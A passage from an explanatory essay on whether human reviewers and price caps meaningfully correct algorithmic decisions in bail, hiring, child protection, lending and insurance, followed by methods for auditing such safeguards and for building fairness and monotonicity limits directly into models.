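The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used the rest of the report on each defendant. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people for having an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will return to court. They also gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, for example that the defendant was a threat to others. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release,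 the weaker judges became harsher towards low-risk people for a while, with no improvement in results. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

An employer that wants to let only its best reviewers override the model would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of strong judges, but even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, they could not measure individual performance reliably enough to say which judges belonged to the top 10%. The strong and weak judges had similar ages, politics and years of experience, although the strong ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

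Hiring managers also did badly when they overruled a test, according to *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015). The study is older, and its test was much simpler than today's CV-screening systems. It covered 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red, but the 445 managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms' main problem was turnover. Half of their workers left within 99 days, after spending the first several weeks in paid training.

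The economists counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is one-third. The average rate in the real data was 22%.

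Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, job tenure was 6% to 7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation above average.

Hoffman and colleagues tested two possible defenses of the managers, that the greens in those particular months were weak and that the exceptions were better workers who simply left earlier. Greens and yellows who were passed over but later hired at the same firm stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. (Greens also outlasted the yellows hired ahead of them, but only by about 4%, and that estimate was noisy.) In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did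 not get more productive staff. The main weakness is that the economists could see who was hired but not who got an offer, so a manager whose green candidates all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. They argue that declined offers explain little of the result, because it held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs.

Managers who overruled the software more often got worse results, whereas judges' override rates were little guide to how well they decided. An employer has no good reason to expect better decisions from setting a target for more or fewer overrides.

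### When a person catches a fault

The best evidence that reviewers catch a model's mistakes comes from real decisions at the child-protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

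Cheng and colleagues studied the same service in 2022. If staff had always followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. This means the workers weren't just reproducing the algorithm's disparities, though it doesn't prove that they chose the right families.

Discretion has also widened racial gaps. Kentucky introduced a default bail recommendation based on a risk score. The economist Alex Albright reported in 2019 that judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, judges who departed from the sentencing score gave longer sentences to Black defendants, though they were also more lenient towards the young. Youth raises the predicted risk of another crime, but many people think it makes an offender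 less blameworthy. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence for that reason may understand the score but disagree with using it that way.

How good the model is also matters. In the randomised trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, researchers compared judges working alone with the recommendations the scoring tool would have made. The tool made more mistakes than the judges and would have imposed cash bail more often than necessary. A judge who overruled that tool was more likely to be right than one who overruled the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' city, but neither judge could have told from the printout how good the tool was.

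Reviewers may also know things that no model could. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Most of the decisions looked as if the magistrate had followed a few simple rules about age, past warrants and the type of crime. For each magistrate, the researchers found every simple set of rules that predicted the decisions well. Between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, fitted none of these sets. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and found an explanation for every one. Either the data contained an error, the defendant faced charges in another county that the dataset left out, or the magistrate mentioned a detail of the case that nobody records in a database.

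An outsider with only the data would have called those decisions arbitrary, and a firm could easily make the same mistake about unexplained overrides. But the reason behind a decision can be a bad one. The weaker judges were also relying on a detail of the case when the out-of-state address misled them, and Manchanda and colleagues did not check how the decisions turned out.

They also found that magistrates used their discretion inconsistently. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did, which is not much better than chance. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. A model would at least have treated those defendants alike. If a lender lets its staff override refusals and they vary as much as these magistrates, an applicant's chances will depend heavily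 on who reviews the application.

### Green's case against human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks governments should stop relying on reviewers to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that they assume people can do this effectively, which hardly anyone has tested. In the research he reviewed, people trusted bad predictions and rejected good ones. For instance, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

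Green argues that a useless safeguard does damage by making a bad algorithm acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. The score is pointless unless it improves some sentences, which means changing them, and then the court's doubts about its quality matter again.

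Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't excuse the detectives, but he thinks the people who bought and sold the system bear more responsibility than the people they told to use it. An employer with a biased hiring tool can similarly say that a manager made the final choice.

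An online experiment gives Green's argument some support. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to make predictions with advice from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and this share was seven percentage points higher when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. However, they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the decisions became less accurate overall.

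Green's survey of the research is now four years old, and his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms looks too sweeping. He mentions the Allegheny County finding but treats it as an exception. Later studies found that the admissions officers and the judges in the randomised trial did not defer in the way earlier work on automation bias would suggest. Green also complains both that reviewers accept everything and that they override carelessly. Knowing that people in general do both isn't much help, because the first problem calls for encouraging reviewers to disagree and the second for restraining them.

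The best reason to keep reviewers is that some failures are glaring, rare and impossible to foresee. Like some bank supervisors, Green wants the owner of a model that needs many overrides to fix it or stop using it. That is good advice for a known weakness, but it does not help when a data feed breaks or an applicant's record has been merged with a stranger's. Nobody can fix those faults in advance, and a person who reads the file has a fair chance of noticing them. The Texas magistrates often had correct facts that the database lacked.

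But this only justifies using reviewers as a backstop for a model that already works well. It doesn't justify installing a biased model and leaving staff to correct the results, and it doesn't answer Green's point about blame. Green would require an agency to explain in writing why it wants the algorithm, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and wait for the public to review and approve the plan. A private insurer is unlikely to seek public approval for its pricing model, but it could quite easily test its oversight by trying out the model and its reviewers together on real cases before anyone depends on them.

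### Why some reviewers do better than others

The reviewers who did well mostly knew something relevant that the model didn't. Admissions officers read letters of recommendation that the two models never saw. The best bail judges noticed mental illness and poverty. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had only the CVs, and no reason to think they could read them better than the system. But more information isn't enough, because the weakest judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had the same reports as the strongest and focused on the wrong facts. A firm should probably choose which extra facts to show reviewers and leave out the distracting ones.

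According to Green, experiments have found that having a model explain its predictions does not help people make better use of them, and can make people trust a wrong prediction more. Training reduces automation bias but does not get rid of it. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the model's suggestion has been more promising.

Reviewers also need to find out how their decisions turned out. In a 2018 experiment, members of the public predicted surprisingly well which offenders would be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this to the participants learning immediately whether each prediction was right. In later experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse.

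Most real reviewers get little feedback, and what they get is one-sided. The hiring managers in the 15 firms were recruiters who probably did not supervise the people they hired, so they may not have known how soon the people they hired as exceptions left. A bail judge hears about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but never hears that a man she jailed would have turned up to court. Similarly, a fraud reviewer at a payments firm may soon learn if he lifted a crook's suspension, but may never learn that he upheld an honest customer's. Over the years he will probably become too harsh, because every case he hears about will seem to justify harshness.

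None of these studies deliberately varied how long reviewers had, so the evidence about time is limited. The bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from the report. The best and worst judges both worked under these conditions, so time can't fully explain the difference in their performance. But reviewers must need some minimum amount of time. Cigna's physicians spent little more than a second on each denial, and even an expert could not read a patient's file that quickly.

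Incentives can change a reviewer's decisions without changing what the reviewer believes. Albright, now at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One likely reason is that a judge who followed the recommendation could point to it if the released defendant committed a crime. In an insurance company, the same incentive could work against customers, because a clerk who pays a claim that the model recommended refusing takes the blame if the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

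Public scrutiny doesn't reliably help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before their own competitive elections, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

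Whether reviewers catch a mistake may depend most on what kind of mistake it is. A reviewer can spot a risk score that contradicts everything the caller has just said about a family by looking at a single file, and workers in Allegheny County often did. Bias against a group is very hard to see one case at a time. If a hiring system favours white candidates in 74% of close calls, as the moderately biased one did for well-paid jobs, a manager who sees ten of its recommendations will typically find about seven that favour the white candidate. A fair system would produce seven or more about 17% of the time by chance, so even an alert manager could not be sure that anything was wrong. Each choice might also be easy to defend, since the candidates were equally qualified. An analyst could detect the bias without reading any CVs by comparing 1,000 recommendations by race, since about 740 would favour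 white candidates.

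## Testing whether a safeguard changes outcomes

Laws and policies on human oversight do not count rubber-stamping as oversight, but Green points out that they give no standard for telling whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight that is not meaningful "fictional human oversight". It recommends that organisations stop relying on the claim that a human is in the loop and explicitly test reviewers' power to disagree. Caps also need testing, because the wording of a cap does not show how many prices it changes.

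### The steps of an audit

1. Record the raw output and the final one for every decision, along with the reviewer's name, the time spent and the reason given. Nobody can reconstruct these later.
2. Define the harm in writing before looking at any results. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 apparent errors by medical AI systems. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. A lender might count a refusal as wrong if two underwriters, working separately from the full file, would both reverse it.
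3. Compare outcomes with and without the safeguard. The raw output shows what the firm would have charged or decided otherwise, which is enough to measure the direct effect. Indirect effects, such as customers leaving, require a trial in which the firm applies the safeguard to a random half of cases.
4. Break the result down by group and by score. An average can hide a group that the safeguard harms, or the low-scoring job candidates whose files nobody opens.
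5. Repeat the audit on a fixed schedule and whenever the firm retrains the model, since either the model or its reviewers may have changed.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also asks firms to write down the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. Setting these in advance stops a firm from deciding afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

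### What to measure for a cap

The binding rate is the share of cases in which a cap or floor changes the output. A firm can count these cases from a log like Dataiku's. Suppose an insurer's cap lowers 300 of 10,000 renewal prices by an average of £40. The binding rate is 3%, and those customers save £12,000 in total. If the insurer then adds £1.24 to each of the other 9,700 bills, an increase hardly anyone would notice, it recovers all the money.

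An auditor can find out who pays for the cap by comparing margins, with and without the cap, on policies whose prices don't reach it. The raw outputs alone may not reveal this, because the insurer could have put the extra £1.24 into the model's base price. They do show who gains and who loses from the cap itself, which is how The Markup exposed Allstate's plan for Maryland.

A cap can be useful even if its binding rate is zero. For example, a cap meant to stop a data fault from causing a £2,000 bill should hardly ever bind. The firm can test it by feeding absurd prices into a copy of the system and checking that none appears in the output.

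If final prices bunch at the limit, they should be compared with the model's raw outputs. Some bunching occurs because the cap reduces higher outputs to the limit. With a £150 cap, it is more worrying if customers with raw outputs of £130 also pay £150, because the firm is then using the cap as a target. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examined American credit cards in the 1980s, when most issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates. An earlier version of the paper reported that well over half of the issuers charged exactly the ceiling, including a significant proportion that it did not constrain. Knittel and Stango attribute this to tacit collusion, in which competitors settle on a high price without discussing it. The practice became harder to sustain as the card market became national.

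A firm can also recover the money through a charge that the cap does not cover. Suppose a cap reduces a premium from £600 to £560, and the insurer raises the interest on monthly payments from £40 to £70 a year and the excess from £250 to £350. If one customer in ten claims each year, the excess costs an average of £25 before the change and £35 after it. The average customer pays a total of £665 a year both before and after the change, so the cap has saved them nothing.

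According to the FCA, Britain's renewal rule covers add-ons as well as the main policy, so insurers can't use add-on prices to get around it. Interest on monthly payments is harder to police, and the FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* raises the concern that some people who pay monthly may not get a fair price for the credit. The consumer group Fairer Finance found it strange that the regulator had distanced itself from the idea that the rule led insurers to reduce their cover. An audit that checked only premiums would miss both unfairly priced credit and reduced cover.

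### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong, and two teams of reviewers each check the full set.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 60 |
| Override rate | 3% | 0.6% |
| Wrong decisions put right | 90 | 48 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 210 | 12 |
| Override precision | 30% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 22.5% | 12% |
| Errors left | 520 | 364 |

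Most of Team A's overrides are mistakes, so they raise the number of errors from 400 to 520. Team B's overrides reduce it to 364. Team A still looks better on override rate, which is five times Team B's, and on catch rate, which ignores the correct decisions a team overturns. Team B is not a strong safeguard either, since it leaves 352 of the model's 400 mistakes in place.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. Often the costs differ. Let G be the gain from correcting a wrong decision, L the loss from spoiling a right one, and p the override precision. The average override is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

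p > L/(G + L)

If a correction gains £400 and a spoiled decision loses £100, the break-even line falls to 20%. Team A's overrides are then worth £15,000 (90 × £400 − 210 × £100), still less than Team B's £18,000. With the two amounts swapped, the line rises to 80% and Team B only breaks even. The first case may apply when an override lifts the suspension of an honest driver who is losing a week's income, and the second when an override approves a large loan that the borrower can't repay. The firm also has to decide whether to count only its own losses or the customer's too.

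The catch rate has to cover all the model's mistakes, including the ones that never reached a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on checking AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. In the earlier lending example, the flag sent reviewers 120 of the 200 wrong refusals. If they correct 60, they have caught half of the errors they saw, but the catch rate is 30%.

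In practice, the firm has no list of the 400 mistakes, but it can estimate how many there are by asking experts to redo a random sample of decisions without seeing the earlier answers. If they find 20 errors among 500 decisions, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 5.7%. The model could therefore have made about 230 to 570 mistakes in 10,000 decisions.

Team B's results could also look worse when broken down by group. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the model makes 120 of its 400 errors on them. Team B might correct 44 errors and add 4 among the majority, but correct 4 and add 8 among the minority. Errors would then fall from 280 to 240 for the majority and rise from 120 to 124 for the minority. The 12 overrides in the minority group are too few to prove anything, so the firm would have to combine several months of data before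 blaming the reviewers.

### Planting known mistakes

A firm can measure the catch rate more directly by mixing seeded cases, decisions it already knows to be bad, into the reviewers' normal queue. It counts how many of these cases the reviewers correct and removes the cases before they affect anyone.

If reviewers catch 35 of 100 planted bad decisions, the estimated catch rate is 35%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 26% to 44%. Halving the margin would take 400 cases. The firm should also plant some good decisions, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 100 bad ones.

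Finding out whether there is a problem at all takes fewer cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. The chance that all 17 miss is 0.75 to the power of 17, which is less than 1%. If only 1% of audits would reveal a failure, it would take 459 audits to have the same chance of finding one.

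Airports have the most experience with seeding. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, and the system tells the screener at once whether a reported threat was planted. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many have to retrain. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results on covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. When a screener's score on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

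Scores on planted images therefore help tell good screeners from bad ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted images. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

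Scoring individuals reliably takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job, which took between 159 and 324 images. The number of images needed grew over the years as the average score approached 90% and the differences between screeners shrank. Scores may have risen because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images.

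Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A queue full of planted errors would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. The airport planted images on only 2.9% of bags.

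Planted errors may make reviewers more alert only to the kinds of error that are planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters. Planting extra examples of one letter helped them find that letter, but not one that was never planted. Reviewers who keep meeting planted income errors may similarly get better at spotting wrong incomes but not mistaken identities. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) found that planting tumours in simulated breast screening raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in distinguishing cases with tumours from those without.

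In loan or job applications, seeding suits plain factual faults, such as a salary with a missing digit or two customers merged into one record. Unfair refusals are harder to test this way because they can look sound on file, whereas a gun is visible in an X-ray and everyone agrees what it is. To test for bias, a firm could send reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the decisions over several hundred pairs. Someone must also be ready to answer as the invented applicant if a reviewer phones, or reviewers will soon learn to recognise the fake files. The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which the firm gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the system.

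Sometimes a real software fault can test reviewers without the need for invented cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examined a period when the software used by Allegheny County's child-protection service had miscalculated some risk scores. Staff referred for investigation 57% of the calls that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, a lower share than when the mark was correct. After discovering a bug, a firm can recompute the affected outputs and see which errors its reviewers had caught.

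### Random assignment, blind decisions and time

Firms should assign cases to reviewers at random where they can. If the most experienced reviewer gets the hardest cases, her results will look worse than they should. When ten reviewers each get a random 1,000 cases and one overrides 1% of them while another overrides 8%, the difference must come mostly from the reviewers. The judge studies relied on case assignment that was already close to random.

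Random assignment also helps when nobody can say which decision was right. A firm with two equally accurate models could copy the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues and randomly choose which model's score each reviewer sees. If decisions follow the score shown, the arbitrary choice of model is affecting them despite the review. Reviewers whose decisions do not follow the score could still be wrong.

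Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer makes it possible to measure how that answer changes their decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software built and tested by AI, recommends recording how often reviewers commit to a judgement before the machine's verdict appears, and how often the two disagree. Suppose a reviewer's blind answer differs from the model's in 100 cases, and the reviewer is right in 40 of them. After seeing the model's answers, he accepts them in 90 cases and overrides them in 10, correctly in 8. His override precision is 80%, but he has abandoned 32 correct answers. Deferring was still better than keeping all 100 of his answers, which would have fixed 40 errors and created 60. Finding out what distinguished the 32 cases would be useful for training.

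Review times are easy to log, and a time of about a second, as at Cigna, rules out a careful reading. But a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent them on something else. A firm can learn more by randomly assigning some reviewers 20 files a day and others 40, with the same planted errors in both sets. If the first group catches 50% of the errors and the second only 20%, 40 files a day is too many.

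### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Suppose reviewers overturn 100 of 1,000 refusals and 92 of those borrowers repay. The repayments suggest that the overrides were sensible, but they don't show how many of the other 900 applicants would have repaid. When a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal, no repayment record will show that it was a mistake. Repayment data can therefore reveal that reviewers were too generous, but not that they were too harsh. Child protection has a similar gap, because *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* could check whether a family was accepted for services only if staff had sent the call on for investigation.

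The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the applicants whose refusals reviewers upheld. If the lender makes 50 such loans and 30 borrowers repay, the repayment rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. A lender that needs 90% to repay could conclude that the refusals were justified as a group. Fifty loans would be too few to show much about any particular set of applicants, such as the self-employed. Twenty people would also have debts they could not repay, so the loans should be small and the lender should absorb the losses.

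Less risky methods rely on more assumptions. If applications are randomly assigned to reviewers, a lender can use the lenient reviewers' results to judge the strict ones, as economists did with bail judges. It can also look up whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, though the other lender may have offered easier terms. A third option is to have experts re-evaluate the refused applications, which requires no outcome data, but the experts may share the reviewers' prejudices.

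### Signs of a cosmetic safeguard

Each of these signs justifies a check, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override | The model is rarely wrong | Plant known errors and have experts redo a random sample |
| A cap never changes a price | The firm set it to catch rare faults | Run absurd prices through a test copy |
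| Reviews take a few seconds | The cases are simple | Compare catch rates on seeded cases for quick and slow reviews |
| Nearly all overrides follow complaints | Customers supply facts the file lacked | Plant errors that are visible in the file |
| Most overrides give the same reason | The model has one recurring fault | Read 20 of the files, then fix the model |
| Prices bunch at the cap | The raw outputs were higher | Look for raw outputs below the cap |

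A reviewer who never overrides a model over a short period may still be reviewing it properly. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of finding nothing to correct in 200 cases. In 5,000 cases the chance is under 1%, so a reviewer who still had no overrides would need to explain why. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is therefore too strict about short periods when it says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* is more careful. It says that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and also can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them.

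## Building the limit into the model

If an audit shows that caps and reviewers correct too little, or keep correcting the same fault, the firm can change the model instead. It can withhold information from the model, allow an input to move the result in only one direction, train the model under a limit, or narrow the model's choices.

### Leaving out an input

A firm that doesn't want a model to use sex or ethnicity can delete that column before training, but the remaining columns can still act as proxies for it.

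Suppose 1,000 drivers are split equally between two groups. Group A costs an average of £300 a year in claims and group B £400. Four-fifths of group A live in the north of a city and four-fifths of group B in the south, but location has no effect of its own on claims. A model trained on location alone will charge £320 in the north, where 400 drivers from A live alongside 100 from B, and £380 in the south. Group A then pays £332 on average and group B £368, so over a third of the original gap remains. A second proxy, such as occupation, would restore more of it. Some drivers also pay more than before, such as those from group A who live in the south, whose price rises from £300 to £380.

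Deleting a column such as gender from a model's data can even reverse the gap between groups. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, tested this on 100,000 motor policies. With gender included, the model predicted higher average costs for men. Without it, the model used age as a proxy for gender, and because the women in the data included many older drivers, women's average premium rose above men's. Young women paid more than their expected cost, and young men paid less.

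Insurers that never ask about race can still charge by it indirectly. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white ones of comparable risk. To look for proxies, they fitted an equation to each insurer's quotes twice, with and without race. If the apparent effect of a rating factor shifts a lot between the two, the factor was partly standing in for race. The usual formula for judging such shifts flagged no insurer, because it treats the two equations as independent even though both describe the same quotes. A corrected formula flagged 16. The data cover zip codes, not individual drivers, and the racial categories are estimates, so the result illustrates the test but does not settle whether any one company discriminates.

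Instead of deleting an input, a firm can restrict it or remove its connection with the group. Wang and Chen compared these options in their simulated insurance market, where one factor doubled a customer's expected claims and was more common in one group. The table gives their results for an insurer with an average mix of customers.

| Treatment of the factor | Average premium in the costlier group, per $1 in the other | Costlier group's actual claims, as a share of predicted claims |
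|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | $1.32 | 98% |
| Effect capped at 1.5 times | $1.26 | 102% |
| Banned | $1.16 | 108% |
| All inputs stripped of their correlation with the group | $1.00 | 120% |

To remove group differences from an input, the modeller subtracts the group's average from each person's value. If group A drives 8,000 miles a year on average and group B 10,000, someone who drives 9,000 counts as 1,000 above average in A and 1,000 below in B. This closes the gap between the groups completely, but people with the same mileage get different prices if they belong to different groups, and the insurer has to know or guess each customer's group when it quotes.

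Another method needs to know customers' groups only during training. The modeller includes group membership in the model, calculates what each customer would pay as a member of each group, and charges the average, weighted by group size. In the example of the divided city, every driver pays £350 wherever they live, as they should. In Boonen and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the difference between men's and women's premiums but did not remove it.

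### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotonic constraint ensures that raising an input can move the result in only one direction. A lender might require that a credit score never fall when income rises and everything else stays the same.

Suppose 10% of borrowers earning £20,000 default, 6% of those on £30,000, 8% on £40,000 and 3% on £50,000, with equal numbers in each band. The higher rate at £40,000 is probably noise, but an unconstrained model may copy it and rate a borrower as riskier after a pay rise from £30,000 to £40,000. If the model is constrained so that predicted risk can't rise with income, the best fit gives both middle bands a risk of 7%.

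Many credit models consist of hundreds of small decision trees, which split borrowers by questions such as whether they earn over £35,000. The training software compares the predicted risk on each side of a possible split and rejects the split if the higher earners are predicted to be riskier. It also limits later splits so that they cannot reverse this order.

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance, using five public credit datasets and three software libraries. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.6% to 0.9% on average, depending on the library. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and a million borrowers, the loss was typically under 0.2%. The largest loss, 2.0% to 2.9%, was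 on a dataset of about 10,500 Polish companies, where the constraints covered 41 of 64 inputs. A standard measure of error in the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13% on that dataset.

Choosing the wrong direction reduces performance far more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset it exceeded 21%. Koklev therefore set directions only where economic reasoning and earlier research supported them, checked them against the training data, and left doubtful inputs, such as age, unconstrained.

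A monotonic constraint only guarantees the direction in which the score can move when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A borrower who gets a raise by changing jobs may still see her score fall, because her time with her current employer drops to zero. A model can also satisfy every monotonic constraint while using postcode as a proxy for race.

### Training under a limit

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest error. Constrained training searches only among models that keep some measure of harm within a limit:

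minimise error, subject to harm ≤ limit

A common shortcut adds the harm to the error, multiplied by a fixed penalty c:

minimise error + c × harm

The two can give different answers. Imagine that a lender has three candidate models and wants harm of no more than 6.

| Model | Error | Harm | Error + c × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 + 10c |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 + 6c |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The constraint selects B, which has the smaller error of the two models that comply. No penalty selects B, because A has the lowest total when c is below 0.4 and C has the lowest when c is above 0.4. A breaks the limit, and C gives up more accuracy than necessary.

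The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier m that changes during training:

error + m × (harm − limit)

The software adjusts the model to reduce this sum, then updates the multiplier:

new m = the larger of 0 and m + step × (harm − limit)

The multiplier grows while the model breaks the limit and shrinks when there is room to spare. For instance, a lender's most accurate model might leave a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and the lender wants at most 6. If moving away from 10 adds (gap − 10)² to the error, the sum is smallest when 2(gap − 10) + m = 0, which gives a gap of 10 − m/2. With a step of 1, training goes like this:

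| Multiplier | Best gap | Points over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 8, where it settles | 6 | 0 |

A fixed penalty of 1 would have left a gap of 9.5 points, and a penalty of 10 would have cut it to 5 points but reduced accuracy more than necessary. The right value is 8, but the lender could find it only by trial and error or by solving the constrained problem.

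In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue that firms should stop using fixed penalties for requirements they regard as non-negotiable. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The Lagrangian method hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. In another task, finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas the Lagrangian method needs only one.

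They also argue that a limit improves accountability. An auditor can check a limit of 6 points, and raising it to 8 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 8 to 4 has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A penalty is still the better choice when the firm only wants to discourage something and there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. The Lagrangian method can also be unstable. On a problem that resembled the choice between A, B and C but had a continuous range of options, the basic version did not settle, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the multiplier.

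Some limits can be built into the model's structure. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model of small-business loan defaults with a layer that makes the smallest changes to the raw outputs that bring the group averages within 0.01 of each other. The layer compares rural businesses with others, and new businesses with established ones. If two equally large groups averaged 0.12 and 0.08, the layer would move them to 0.105 and 0.095. Computing these averages requires a batch of applicants, so a lender that decides one case at a time could use such a layer only with averages from another source.

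### Equal treatment of groups as a constraint

Much of today's practice goes back to Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They found a way to impose fairness limits with ordinary training software, by changing how much each mistake costs. For a lender, the steps are roughly these:

1. Write the limit as an inequality. Here, each group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by at most two percentage points.
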